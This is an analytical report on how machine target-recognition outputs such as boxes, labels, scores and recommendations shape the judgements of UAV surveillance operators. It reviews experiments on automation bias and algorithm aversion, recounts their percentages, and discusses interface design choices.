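# Human-machine teaming in UAV surveillance and targeting: how a system's own conclusions shape the operator's judgement

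## What the operator does and what the system can say

An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft that people fly or supervise from a distance. Armed forces use UAVs mostly for surveillance. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, current as of January 2025, lists intelligence collection as the aircraft's primary job and includes daylight cameras, infrared cameras and an imaging radar among its sensors. The aircraft sends its images to people on the ground, often on another continent, who have to decide what the images show.

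Automatic target recognition software now processes many of the same pictures. It detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as truck, tank or person. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a target as any object of military interest, which includes many things that nobody intends to attack. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, separates fully automatic recognition, as in a missile's seeker, from aided recognition, where the software annotates the image and a person makes the final decision. Human-machine teaming in UAV surveillance is the aided kind. Aided systems are a type of decision-support system, which offers a person information, an assessment or a recommendation that the person may accept or reject.

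A machine conclusion is any output that expresses the system's own judgement about the scene. Steadying or brightening the picture involves no such judgement, and the viewer still has to work out what is in it. A box around one vehicle is a machine conclusion because the software has done part of that work by picking the vehicle out from everything else in view.

Armed forces want this help because they collect more video than people can watch. Hollock (2017), in *Flexibility Versus Expertise*, put the amount the US Air Force collects at more than 30,000 hours a month. Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013), in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, recommended software that directs analysts' attention to the significant frames. The US military's Maven programme has since put object detection software of this kind into service.

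### The work, from search to report

The example used throughout is invented. A UAV circles a village in the early evening. A truck with a canvas cover is parked at the edge of the village, half under some trees. The operator has to work out whether the truck is military or civilian. "Operator" here means the person who judges what the sensors show, either a sensor operator or an image analyst.

The operator's work starts with search. An ordinary UAV video camera has a narrow view, known in military slang as the "soda straw". A 2012 study by the research institute RAND, *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*, put its coverage at tens or hundreds of square metres, against several square kilometres for a wide-area sensor that delivered only two frames a second. The operator finds a truck with the narrow camera only if somebody points the camera at it, while the wide-area sensor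 puts the truck on the screen along with everything else in the area. Search can be very dull. Hollock describes missions in which the aircraft stays over one area for an entire shift and nothing significant happens, while on other days the same analyst supports troops under fire.

The next stage is detection, which means noticing that something is there that deserves a closer look. Clutter makes this difficult. The textbook chapter defines clutter as objects that resemble targets but aren't. Its examples include a hot patch of ground and an opening between two trees, either of which could be mistaken for a warm engine at the edge of a village.

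Classification determines what kind of object it is. Ratches divides this step into coarse classification (tracked or wheeled) followed by recognition (truck or tank), but *Definitions and Performance Measures* uses "classification" for every level, and this report follows that simpler usage. Identification is more specific. For Ratches it means telling an M1 tank from a T72, and in the village it would mean naming the truck's make and model. Analysts sometimes also need to establish that this is the same truck they saw last week, which is called fingerprinting.

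None of these steps quite answers the question about the village truck. Some civilians drive old army trucks. Armies also use commercial vehicles, and the textbook chapter includes these among possible targets, whether or not they have been modified to carry weapons. A label reading "military truck" could therefore mean a model that armies buy or a truck that an army is using today. Software that works from appearance can support the first reading much better than the second, which depends on where the truck came from, who gets out of it and what they unload. Ratches lists intent among the hardest things to identify, and he was writing about people as well as machines. If the interface does not make clear which meaning applies, the operator can easily mistake one for the other.

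The operator's last task is to write a report or approve someone else's. In the US Air Force cells that RAND studied, the main product was a running text chat with the unit on the ground, and the final written report largely recorded that chat. Hollock notes that when an armed UAV supports troops, the video analysts are responsible for telling the pilot about any risk to civilians or possible breach of the law of armed conflict before the pilot uses a weapon. By then, an identification that began as "truck, probably military" may have been repeated in the chat without the "probably".

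### Who shares the work

Two people fly a Reaper: a pilot, who also commands the mission, and a sensor operator. In 2007 the US Army's smaller Shadow similarly had an air vehicle operator and a payload operator. Cummings, Marquez and Visser (2007), in *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation*, looked at how one person might do both jobs and found that recognising targets took the payload operator's constant attention. They proposed automatic detection and recognition, specifically of small-arms fire, as part of the remedy. Efforts to reduce the crew commonly bring machine conclusions to the screen in this way. If the software is introduced to save an operator, the remaining one has to check its output while also flying the aircraft.

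Behind the crew stands an analysis cell, which may be far from both the crew and the aircraft. RAND's account of the US Air Force cell is from 2012 and staffing has probably changed since, but it shows how finely the work can divide:

- An imagery analyst keeps eyes on the video and logs events.
- A report editor turns the log into products that others can use.
- A tactical communicator, or screener, handles the exchange with the supported unit.
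- A mission supervisor oversees the daily work, and a mission commander runs the whole operation.
- In some cells a correlation analyst looks for chances to point one sensor at something that another has found.

A mission coordinator works alongside the pilot and sensor operator. Keeping one patrol in the air around the clock could take as many as 30 video analysts, allowing for shifts, leave and illness.

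Which of these people see the machine's conclusion matters for interface design. Suppose the sensor operator and the imagery analyst both call the truck military. The commander has two independent opinions if each judged the video without help, but may have little more than one if both saw the same machine label first. The chat log will not show which of these happened.

### The forms a machine conclusion takes

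The basic design in the textbook chapter has two stages. A detector scans the frame for candidate regions, and a classifier then discards the clutter and assigns a category to what remains. The output is a target report with at least a location, one or more classes and a probability estimate for them. The interface designer decides which parts of that report the operator sees.

| Form | The truck at the village edge | What is left to the operator |
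|---|---|---|
| Box | A rectangle surrounds the truck | Deciding what it is and whether it matters |
| Label | "Military truck" appears beside the box | Deciding whether the class is right |
| Alert | A tone sounds as the truck enters the view | Deciding whether to break off other work |
| Score | "0.82" appears beside the label | Deciding what the number means and whether it is enough |
| Ranking | The truck stands third in a list of forty vehicles | Deciding how far down the list to look |
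| Recommendation | "Report as military vehicle" | Accepting or rejecting the proposal |
| Action unless vetoed | The system sends the report in 20 seconds unless the operator cancels it | Noticing an error in time to stop it |

Real interfaces combine these. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional analyst whose system scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to an opposing army. The system classifies everyone who scores seven or above as a member. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject one man's score of seven, and confirms it after skipping part of the evidence. Because the story is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it does show how a cut-off converts a score into a label. A one-point difference, between six and seven, determines whether the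 system presents someone to the analyst as a member of the enemy force.

Even a plain box is not fully neutral, because it draws the operator's eye towards the truck it marks and away from the unmarked van beside it.

The operator and the software may also be working from different data. In one example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the software receives 14 bits per pixel at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30 frames a second with the annotations drawn on top. The label on the truck may rest on a faint difference in heat that the operator's screen cannot display. The operator may know something the software does not, such as that it is market day. So a disagreement between the two does not in itself show which is wrong.

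### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

When software is meant to flag military trucks, a flagged military truck is a hit, an unflagged one is a miss, and a flagged civilian truck is a false alarm. Experimenters score people in the same terms. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) counted hits and false alarms for operators who watched several videos at once.

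All of these counts require somebody to know the truth. According to the textbook chapter, "image truth" is more realistically expert opinion, which image analysts form with the help of records from the ground where they can get them. That may be good enough to establish the make of a truck, but to establish whether an army was using it that evening, a tester needs to have arranged the scene or to have records from someone who was there.

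The base rate is the share of all inspected objects that belong to the class sought, and it strongly affects how likely an alert is to be correct. In an invented example, operators inspect 1,000 trucks, of which 20 are military, a base rate of 2%. The software flags 90% of the military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones, which gives 18 hits, 2 misses and 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or about 27%, are correct. If half of the 1,000 trucks were military, the same software with the same error rates would produce 450 hits and 25 false alarms, and about 95% of its alerts would be correct.

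The general rule is easiest in odds:

odds that a flagged truck is military = base-rate odds × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In the first case this is 20/980 × 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 49, which is the same 27%. A second look by the operator can raise that figure. Suppose the operator, judging alone, correctly labels 80% of military trucks as military but mislabels 20% of civilian ones. If the operator agrees with the alert, the odds rise fourfold to 72 to 49, or about 60%. This multiplication is valid only if the operator's errors are independent of the software's. If the operator simply repeats the software's label, the figure stays at 27%, however confident the report sounds.

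### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automation more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice. For example, the system labels a grain merchant's truck "military truck", and the operator reports a military vehicle. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system doesn't flag something. For example, no box appears around a military truck, and the operator moves the camera on. Errors of omission are easier to overlook afterwards because they leave no wrong label to point to.

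Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is the better guide. For example, an operator who has seen the software mistake a bus for a troop carrier might ignore its correct label on the truck.

Anchoring is the tendency of a later judgement to move closer to a value or answer seen first. For example, an operator who would have put the chance that a vehicle was a military truck at 50% might see "0.82" on the screen and settle on 70%. Researchers can measure this effect as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice after seeing it, as a share of the distance between their original estimate and the advice. Anchoring need not be a fault if the first value was a good one.

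Anyone who sensibly follows a good adviser will still make some errors, which loose talk of automation bias tends to miss. Suppose that in good daylight the software classifies 90 trucks in 100 correctly and the operator, working alone, 75. An operator who follows the software every time will make 10 errors, all of which will look like blind obedience, but would have made 25 without it. If the software's score drops to 60 at dusk while the operator's stays at 75, an operator who still follows every label will make 40 errors instead of 25, and the 15 extra errors reflect automation bias. An operator shows automation bias by following the advice more than its accuracy in those conditions warrants.

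Applying the test takes some care, because one accuracy figure rarely covers all conditions. Ratches stresses that a measured curve of detections against false alarms applies only to one combination of software, scene, training data and test data, and that a change in the target or the background can change the result. Reliability also depends on whether the system flags a truck. In the village with a 2% base rate, an alert was right about 27% of the time, but the absence of an alert was right for 931 trucks out of 933. The operator therefore has reason to be sceptical of an alert and to place a good deal of trust in the absence of one, although the two military trucks the system missed may be important. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Reporting a merchant's truck as military can endanger people who have no part in the fighting, while reporting a military truck as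 a merchant's may endanger the troops whom the UAV supports.

### The choices a designer or buyer faces

How much any of this matters in practice depends on a question of fact, namely how often operators really do follow wrong advice and how often they throw out correct advice. After that come the choices, which arise for the truck at the village edge in roughly this order:

- What should appear on the screen: a box, a label, a recommendation, and should reasons come with it?
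- Should the operator see the machine conclusion before judging the truck (machine-first order), or record a judgement and only then see it (judge-first order)?
- Should the conclusion appear unprompted, as volunteered advice, or wait until the operator asks, as requested advice?
- How sure must the system be before it flags the truck at all, given that a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms?
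- How much time does the operator need to check the label against the video, and does the workflow allow it?
- How should testers find out whether the arrangement works, and how should operators train for it? Here the basic tool is the wrong-advice trial, a test case in which the testers know that the system's advice is wrong and the operator does not.

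## Whether operators follow wrong advice or reject correct advice

Both kinds of error have cost lives. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting, under extreme stress, the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives this as an example of algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite case, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people in 2003. Failures in the missile's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

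Such cases show that operators can err in either direction, but not which error is more common. Several groups of researchers have tested this experimentally, and their headline results contradict one another. In one pair of experiments, most people abandoned their own judgement when a machine disagreed. In another pair, Israeli military personnel trusted a machine less than they trusted human officers. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, appeared to reject correct advice eleven times as often as they followed wrong advice. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in what each group counted.

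### Giving way to random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, framed a memory task as drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. Only then did a robot partner give its answer, so the order was judge-first. Participants answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They did not know that the robot processed no images. It agreed with them in half of the 12 trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the right answer.

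The first experiment had 135 undergraduate participants. They reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed but in only 1.2% when it agreed, so being asked twice does not explain the reversals. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, and accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The loss over a whole session would have been roughly half of that 18-point drop, because participants almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed.

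In the second experiment, 423 American adults did the same task online with one of three robots and reversed 67.3% of the identifications that the robot disputed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Random advice can push accuracy below chance because, if people are right 65% of the time, a random contradiction is wrong 65% of the time. Someone who always gave way would then be right about 35% of the time.

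The talking humanoid robot made little difference. One of the three robots was a plain device that, after an introduction, only displayed its verdict in a text box, which is closer to a label on a video feed. People gave way to this device in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid.

The robot also told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Holbrook and colleagues had no comparison group without this warning, so it may have helped a little. Still, most people deferred to the robot after hearing it, so a buyer should not rely on a notice that "the final decision rests with the operator" as a safeguard.

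The robot's agreement also raised confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale among participants who kept their answer, although the agreement carried no information. An operator who is unsure about the truck at the village edge could likewise become more confident because the system's label happens to match their first guess, and would then report the truck with more certainty than the video justifies.

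Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to model how armed forces classify images, and they call for tests with people who have relevant expertise. Their experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as readily to a colleague who guessed. If so, the result is about advice in general rather than advice from machines.

### The aircraft task, with the public and with cadets

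Horowitz and Kahn included a human adviser in their study. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, with representative samples except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. Each person judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Participants completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds for each identification and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

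This experiment also used judge-first order. The participant answered, then received a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change the answer. The recommendation came with a statement that the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. Participants in a control condition received no recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong in about half of the rounds with advice.

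People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, and those who had got every one right switched 18% of the time. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the range, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know a little about AI and overrate it.

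Switching is a poor measure of bias because a person who drops a wrong answer for a right one has also switched. A more useful result is in the paper's appendix, which covers only switches between right and wrong answers. Among people with low practice scores, the share of these switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People with more AI background were apparently better at choosing which advice to take.

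In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, 45% of those invited. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The rate of "algorithm aversion", which the researchers define as failing to follow correct advice, was 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the comparison group. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less averse to algorithms.

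The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the experiment randomised the correctness of the advice under both descriptions, so the adviser described as tested was no more accurate. Because the description alone nearly doubled the cadets' switching, it is important that a supplier's statement about testing be true in the conditions where the operator will read it.

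### What the percentages are percentages of

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people gave way when the AI contradicted them. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are about twice as large as those rounds alone should have produced. The totals are close to the number expected if every easy round with AI advice was counted. The researchers used only the five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such rounds. The actual base is 516. For the public, the expected figure is 1,560 and the actual base is 1,592.

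The base therefore seems to include every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of these rounds, so participants had no opportunity to show automation bias in them. Kahn and colleagues' regression avoids this problem by using only the rounds with wrong advice. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, it gives automation bias rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

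Even those figures include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the wrong advice, so they had no correct answer to abandon. The last row of the table gives a rough correction. It assumes that first answers were right as often in the easy rounds as during practice (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public) and divides the figures by those shares.

| Rounds in which people switched to a wrong AI answer | Cadets | Public |
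|---|---|---|
| As a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| As a share of those in which the first answer was right (rough estimate) | about 11% | about 35% |

Holbrook and colleagues' 58.3% was a share of disagreements, so the last row of the table is the right comparison. On that measure, the gap between the public's results in the two tasks is much smaller than the gap between 9% and 58%. The cadets' result is still far below both.

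The aversion figure has a more serious problem, which is that most of the cadets it counts had probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds came with correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as aversion. If no cadet had ever switched after correct advice, "aversion" would have been 50% of rounds, even if every first answer had been correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

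Practice scores again allow a rough estimate of the real rejection rate. Cadets would have given a wrong first answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice, and they switched in about 29, so they rejected roughly half of the corrections. The public would have been wrong in about 382 of 796 such rounds and switched in about 78, a rejection rate of around 80%. These estimates are too uncertain to quote as findings, because they assume an exactly even split between right and wrong advice and the cadet numbers are small. They do show that the cadets could have been much more willing than the public to accept a correction, even though the two groups' aversion figures are nearly identical.

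The same paper's overall switching rates also need careful reading. They are 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the discussion, and the paper does not explain the difference.

In both tasks, the advice was right about half the time in a choice between two answers. That made it worthless, so rejecting it was not, strictly speaking, algorithm aversion. A cadet who scored 77% alone would have done best to ignore the advice every time, including when it was right. These experiments can show that people follow bad advice, but not what they would do with a system that is better than they are.

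### Soldiers who trusted the machine less than an officer

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, makes the strongest claim of aversion. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, and less aversion when the interface explained its recommendations.

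Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, evidently describes the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. He reports no evidence of automation bias and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. He also fairly complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume officers will rubber-stamp a machine's output and seldom cite evidence for this.

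The sample is much closer to the people who use such systems than undergraduates or an online panel are. But Shereshevsky compares two sources of information without measuring either against a known right answer. Suppose, in an invented case, that people accept 70 in 100 recommendations from officers and 60 in 100 from software, when only 40 in 100 deserve acceptance. They trust the software less but still accept far too many of its recommendations. Approval rates alone cannot show whether lower approval was a mistake, because that depends on which source was more accurate.

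The result on explanations has the same limit. Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two sources. A reader's comment under Schneier's post, which cites the paper's figures, says the detail was three points of source data given with each scenario in the second experiment but not the first. If so, other differences between the experiments could explain part of the change.

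According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". That would be a gain, but a smaller gap does not establish it, because an explanation that made people accept everything would also close the gap. In a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Romeo and Conti concluded that designs work best against automation bias when they get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or demanded too much effort could increase misplaced trust. In the village, evidence that the operator can check against the video ("canvas cover, military wheel pattern") would be more useful than a sentence that merely sounds well reasoned.

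Approval rates also do not measure how carefully people check the machine's output. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that armed forces personnel will take less care if they can blame a technological aid when something goes wrong. People can reject a recommendation as carelessly as they can accept it, so lower approval of the machine's recommendations does not show whether that fear is justified.

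### Why the results differ

Differences in counting explain part of the disagreement, but even when the results are counted the same way, Holbrook and colleagues' participants gave way to the system far more often than the cadets did. Whether people could check the answer themselves is probably the best explanation for the rest. In the memory task, the photograph came back without its symbol, so participants could not check which symbol it had carried. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wing and tail with a guide.

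In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, people who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had also been less confident at the start, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Other evidence suggests that uncertainty may matter less than this implies. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, where a feature was entirely hidden, switching rose by only three or four percentage points, though those rounds always came last and people may have been tired or more practised by then.

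While a truck is in view, a UAV operator can check the system's label, "military truck", by zooming in to look for markings. If the camera has moved on and the label remains in the log, the operator can check it only against memory, much like Holbrook and colleagues' participants. Saving the relevant frames with the label would let the operator look again.

People's beliefs about their own ability and the machine's also fit the results. Participants in the second drone experiment rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.78 out of 5 and their own as 2.85. Among the young adults in the aircraft survey, those who agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Deferring to an adviser one sincerely thinks is better is reasonable, so any mistake is in the belief,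 which neither group could test.

The stakes were imaginary in all the studies, and their severity does not explain the different results very well. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike, and most participants still deferred to the machine. The Israeli personnel also faced grave scenarios, but they became more reluctant to trust it.

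The direction of the advice matters more. In both experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people gave up an identification of "enemy" more easily than one of "ally". If their model's coefficients are log-odds, the odds of a reversal were about 1.6 times as high after a first answer of "enemy" as after "ally". So people resisted advice more when it pointed towards killing, which agrees with the Israeli finding that aversion was strongest where collateral damage was high. But this effect is too small to explain the whole difference, since most people in the drone task gave way overall.

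This protection may be weaker in surveillance than in strike decisions. Accepting the recommendation "Report as military vehicle" harms nobody immediately, and any harm comes after others have acted on the report. An operator who would hesitate over a recommendation to fire may accept the label that later justifies it. None of these experiments tested that chain of decisions, so it would be rash to assume that caution about strikes extends to routine labelling.

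Feedback cannot explain much of the disagreement, because participants received so little. In the aircraft task, they got feedback on their own answers during practice but none on the advice during the real rounds. The drone task gave no feedback at all. Participants therefore had no good way to discover that the advice was worthless. Operators often lack feedback too, because it may take weeks to confirm what a truck was, if it is ever confirmed.

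### Whether training protects against both errors

The gap between cadets and public is the best evidence that training helps, but it is only suggestive. Kahn and colleagues point to the cadets' military courses and AI instruction, but the two groups differed in many other ways. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were 72% male and the public sample 43%. Most importantly, the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing, in practice rounds with two possible answers, no time limit and a clear view. Some of them may not have been trying, and a person who clicks at random will sometimes switch to the wrong answer and be counted as showing automation bias.

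The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice score, sex, age, AI background and trust in AI. Something about the cadets protected them, but because training was not randomly assigned, nobody can say whether it was the training, the selection of cadets or effort. The cadets were also students, and Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may behave differently.

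*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that, outside the military, experienced professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent offered more explainable recommendations, but that people who considered themselves experts were reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. Expertise may make people take less advice of every kind, not just algorithmic advice. That would have helped the cadets, whose adviser was right half the time, but it would harm an experienced analyst's judgement if the software could detect a difference in heat that the analyst's screen does not show.

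A buyer therefore cannot treat a low rate of following wrong advice as proof of good judgement, because an operator can achieve it by ignoring the system. A test should compare how often operators accept the system's corrections when they are right and when they are wrong. Operators should accept most of the right ones and few of the wrong ones. To measure this, a tester needs to know each operator's unaided answer as well as the final one.

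### What a short experiment leaves out

The participants in these experiments worked with unfamiliar advice for a few minutes or perhaps an hour, whereas an operator may use the same software for a year. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator has good reason to trust a system that has labelled the last 500 trucks correctly, which makes the 501st label harder to question. So the cadets' resistance to a new and unreliable adviser may not predict how they would treat a familiar and usually reliable one.

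Organisations can also cause over-reliance even when operators are unbiased. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedures made the error. They draw a similar distinction for Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports described operators with only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training individual operators would have changed little.

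For surveillance, the largest gap in this evidence is probably errors of omission, in which an operator misses something the software has not marked. In the drone task the robot always gave an opinion, and in the aircraft task participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure omissions. But operators spend much of their day watching video in which the software has marked nothing. If an operator overlooks an unmarked truck, there is no first answer to compare with a second, so none of the percentages above would include the mistake.

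## What to show: markers, labels, recommendations and reasons

An operator's likelihood of overlooking an unmarked truck depends partly on what the software shows on the rest of the screen. The display for the truck at the village edge could take three forms. The first puts corner marks around the truck, which mean only "object here". The second labels it "military truck, 70%". The third shows the text "recommend report as hostile". Each version leaves the operator less to work out than the one before and includes more that the operator cannot confirm by looking at the video.

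Designers often describe such differences with the model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides the work that automation can take over into four stages, and a designer can automate each one fully, partly or not at all.

| Stage | What software might do in the village |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Keep the camera on the truck while the aircraft circles |
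| Analysing information | Pick the truck out from the trees and compare its shape with known models |
| Choosing | Recommend what the operator should report |
| Acting | Send the report |

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, call the first two stages information automation and the last two decision automation. One system can mix them, as in their example of THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which automates the first three stages to a fairly high level but leaves a person in control of the action. They advise designers to automate information heavily where that helps, but to keep decision automation moderate unless it is completely reliable, which it rarely is.

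This advice is hard to apply to labels, which resemble both information and recommendations. The software arrives at "military truck" by analysing the picture, so the label seems to belong to the second stage, where heavy automation is supposed to be safe. But the operator's job is to identify the vehicle, and once the label is on the screen, the main choice left is whether to agree with it, as it would be with a recommendation. Whether a label is safe therefore depends on whether it affects people as information does or as recommendations do.

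### Marks that show where to look

Corner marks come closest to pure information, and Carretta and colleagues tested them on simulated drone video. Eighteen staff at a US Air Force base watched one, two or four videos at a time and clicked on every SUV with an open tailgate. Each five-minute video showed 250 parked vehicles, ten of which were targets. Six participants worked without help. Another six had an aid that put magenta corner marks around nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles. The last six had a poorer aid, which marked six targets and five other vehicles.

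The marks made almost no difference. Participants found 95.2% of the targets without them and about 94.5% with either aid. False alarms were very rare in every group, so participants were evidently not clicking on every marked vehicle. An open tailgate is easy to see, and a mark doesn't hide it. The number of videos mattered much more. Detection fell from 97.5% with one video to 90.8% with four, and participants rated their workload about five times as high.

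Carretta and colleagues offer two explanations. The task was easy enough that there was little room for improvement, and participants still had to scan every video to notice the marks. They suggest trying sounds or vibration, which an operator can notice without looking at the right part of the screen. They also cite two studies from the 1990s, one with infrared images and one with radar, in which cues made operators more confident but no more accurate.

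An unchanged average could hide an effect of the marks on people's attention. Nine of the ten targets had marks under the better aid. If participants clicked on all nine, a total of about 94.5% means that they found the unmarked one only about 45% of the time, while people without an aid found 95% of all targets. If they found marked and unmarked targets equally often, the marks had no effect on search. The published totals fit either account, or something in between. The poorer aid could hide only a smaller loss, because even if every missed target was unmarked, participants still found about 86% of the unmarked targets. A buyer needs separate scores for marked and unmarked objects to judge how much markers impair the search for unmarked ones.

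A lone mark on a truck is likely to draw the operator's eye away from an unmarked van, and to make it tempting to treat the frame as finished once the truck has been dealt with. The mark's appearance can also hide a change that happens at the same moment. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) cites a 2004 experiment by Durlach in which people watched a military map for changes in the position of icons. They detected 79% of the changes normally, but only 37% when a distracting event, such as a window closing, coincided with the change. A box that appears around the truck just as the van drives away could similarly cause the operator to miss the van leaving.

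Automation can also free attention. In Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser's study, participants identified targets from a UAV, guided a ground robot around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for moving icons. When automatic target recognition helped with the UAV task, they noticed more of the changes on the map, understood the situation better and reported less workload. This aid took over part of a demanding job, whereas the corner marks in Carretta and colleagues' study left participants with the same scanning as before. The map score did not measure how well participants checked the software's identifications, so they may have noticed more on the map partly because they checked less.

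An "object here" marker lets the operator check whether an object is present, but leaves open what it is. The markers give no information about the rest of the frame. The software may have examined an unmarked van and rejected it, or it may not have processed that area at all. Shading the unprocessed ground would let the operator tell these cases apart.

Anything the software adds to the screen also leaves less room for the video. In a later experiment by Carretta and colleagues, 16 people watched four recorded drone videos in either small or large windows. They found 68.3% of the targets with both sizes, but made an average of 3.25 false alarms with the small windows and 1.87 with the large ones. A panel of labels, scores and reasons that halves the height and width of the picture could therefore make it harder to tell a target from a lookalike. Where small windows are unavoidable, Carretta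 and colleagues suggest having someone review snapshots of each suspected target as a second step, although this would slow reports and perhaps lead to more misses.

### Information against recommendations

Three experiments bear directly on whether a system should inform an operator or recommend an answer. In the first, by Crocoll and Coury in 1990, participants in a simulated air-defence task identified targets and decided whether to engage them. An imperfect aid gave some participants status information about each target and gave others a recommended identification. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, the aid's errors did more damage in the group that received recommendations. The label "military truck" is also an identification, so on this evidence it belongs with recommendations, even though the software produces it by analysing a picture.

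The second experiment, reported in Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 approaches in a flight simulator and encounter icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display about the icing, and nine had a command display, which told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

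The result for unfamiliar conditions is a problem for buyers of software meant to help inexperienced staff, because an operator who has never seen a particular model of truck has the most to gain from a correct label but is the least able to notice a wrong one.

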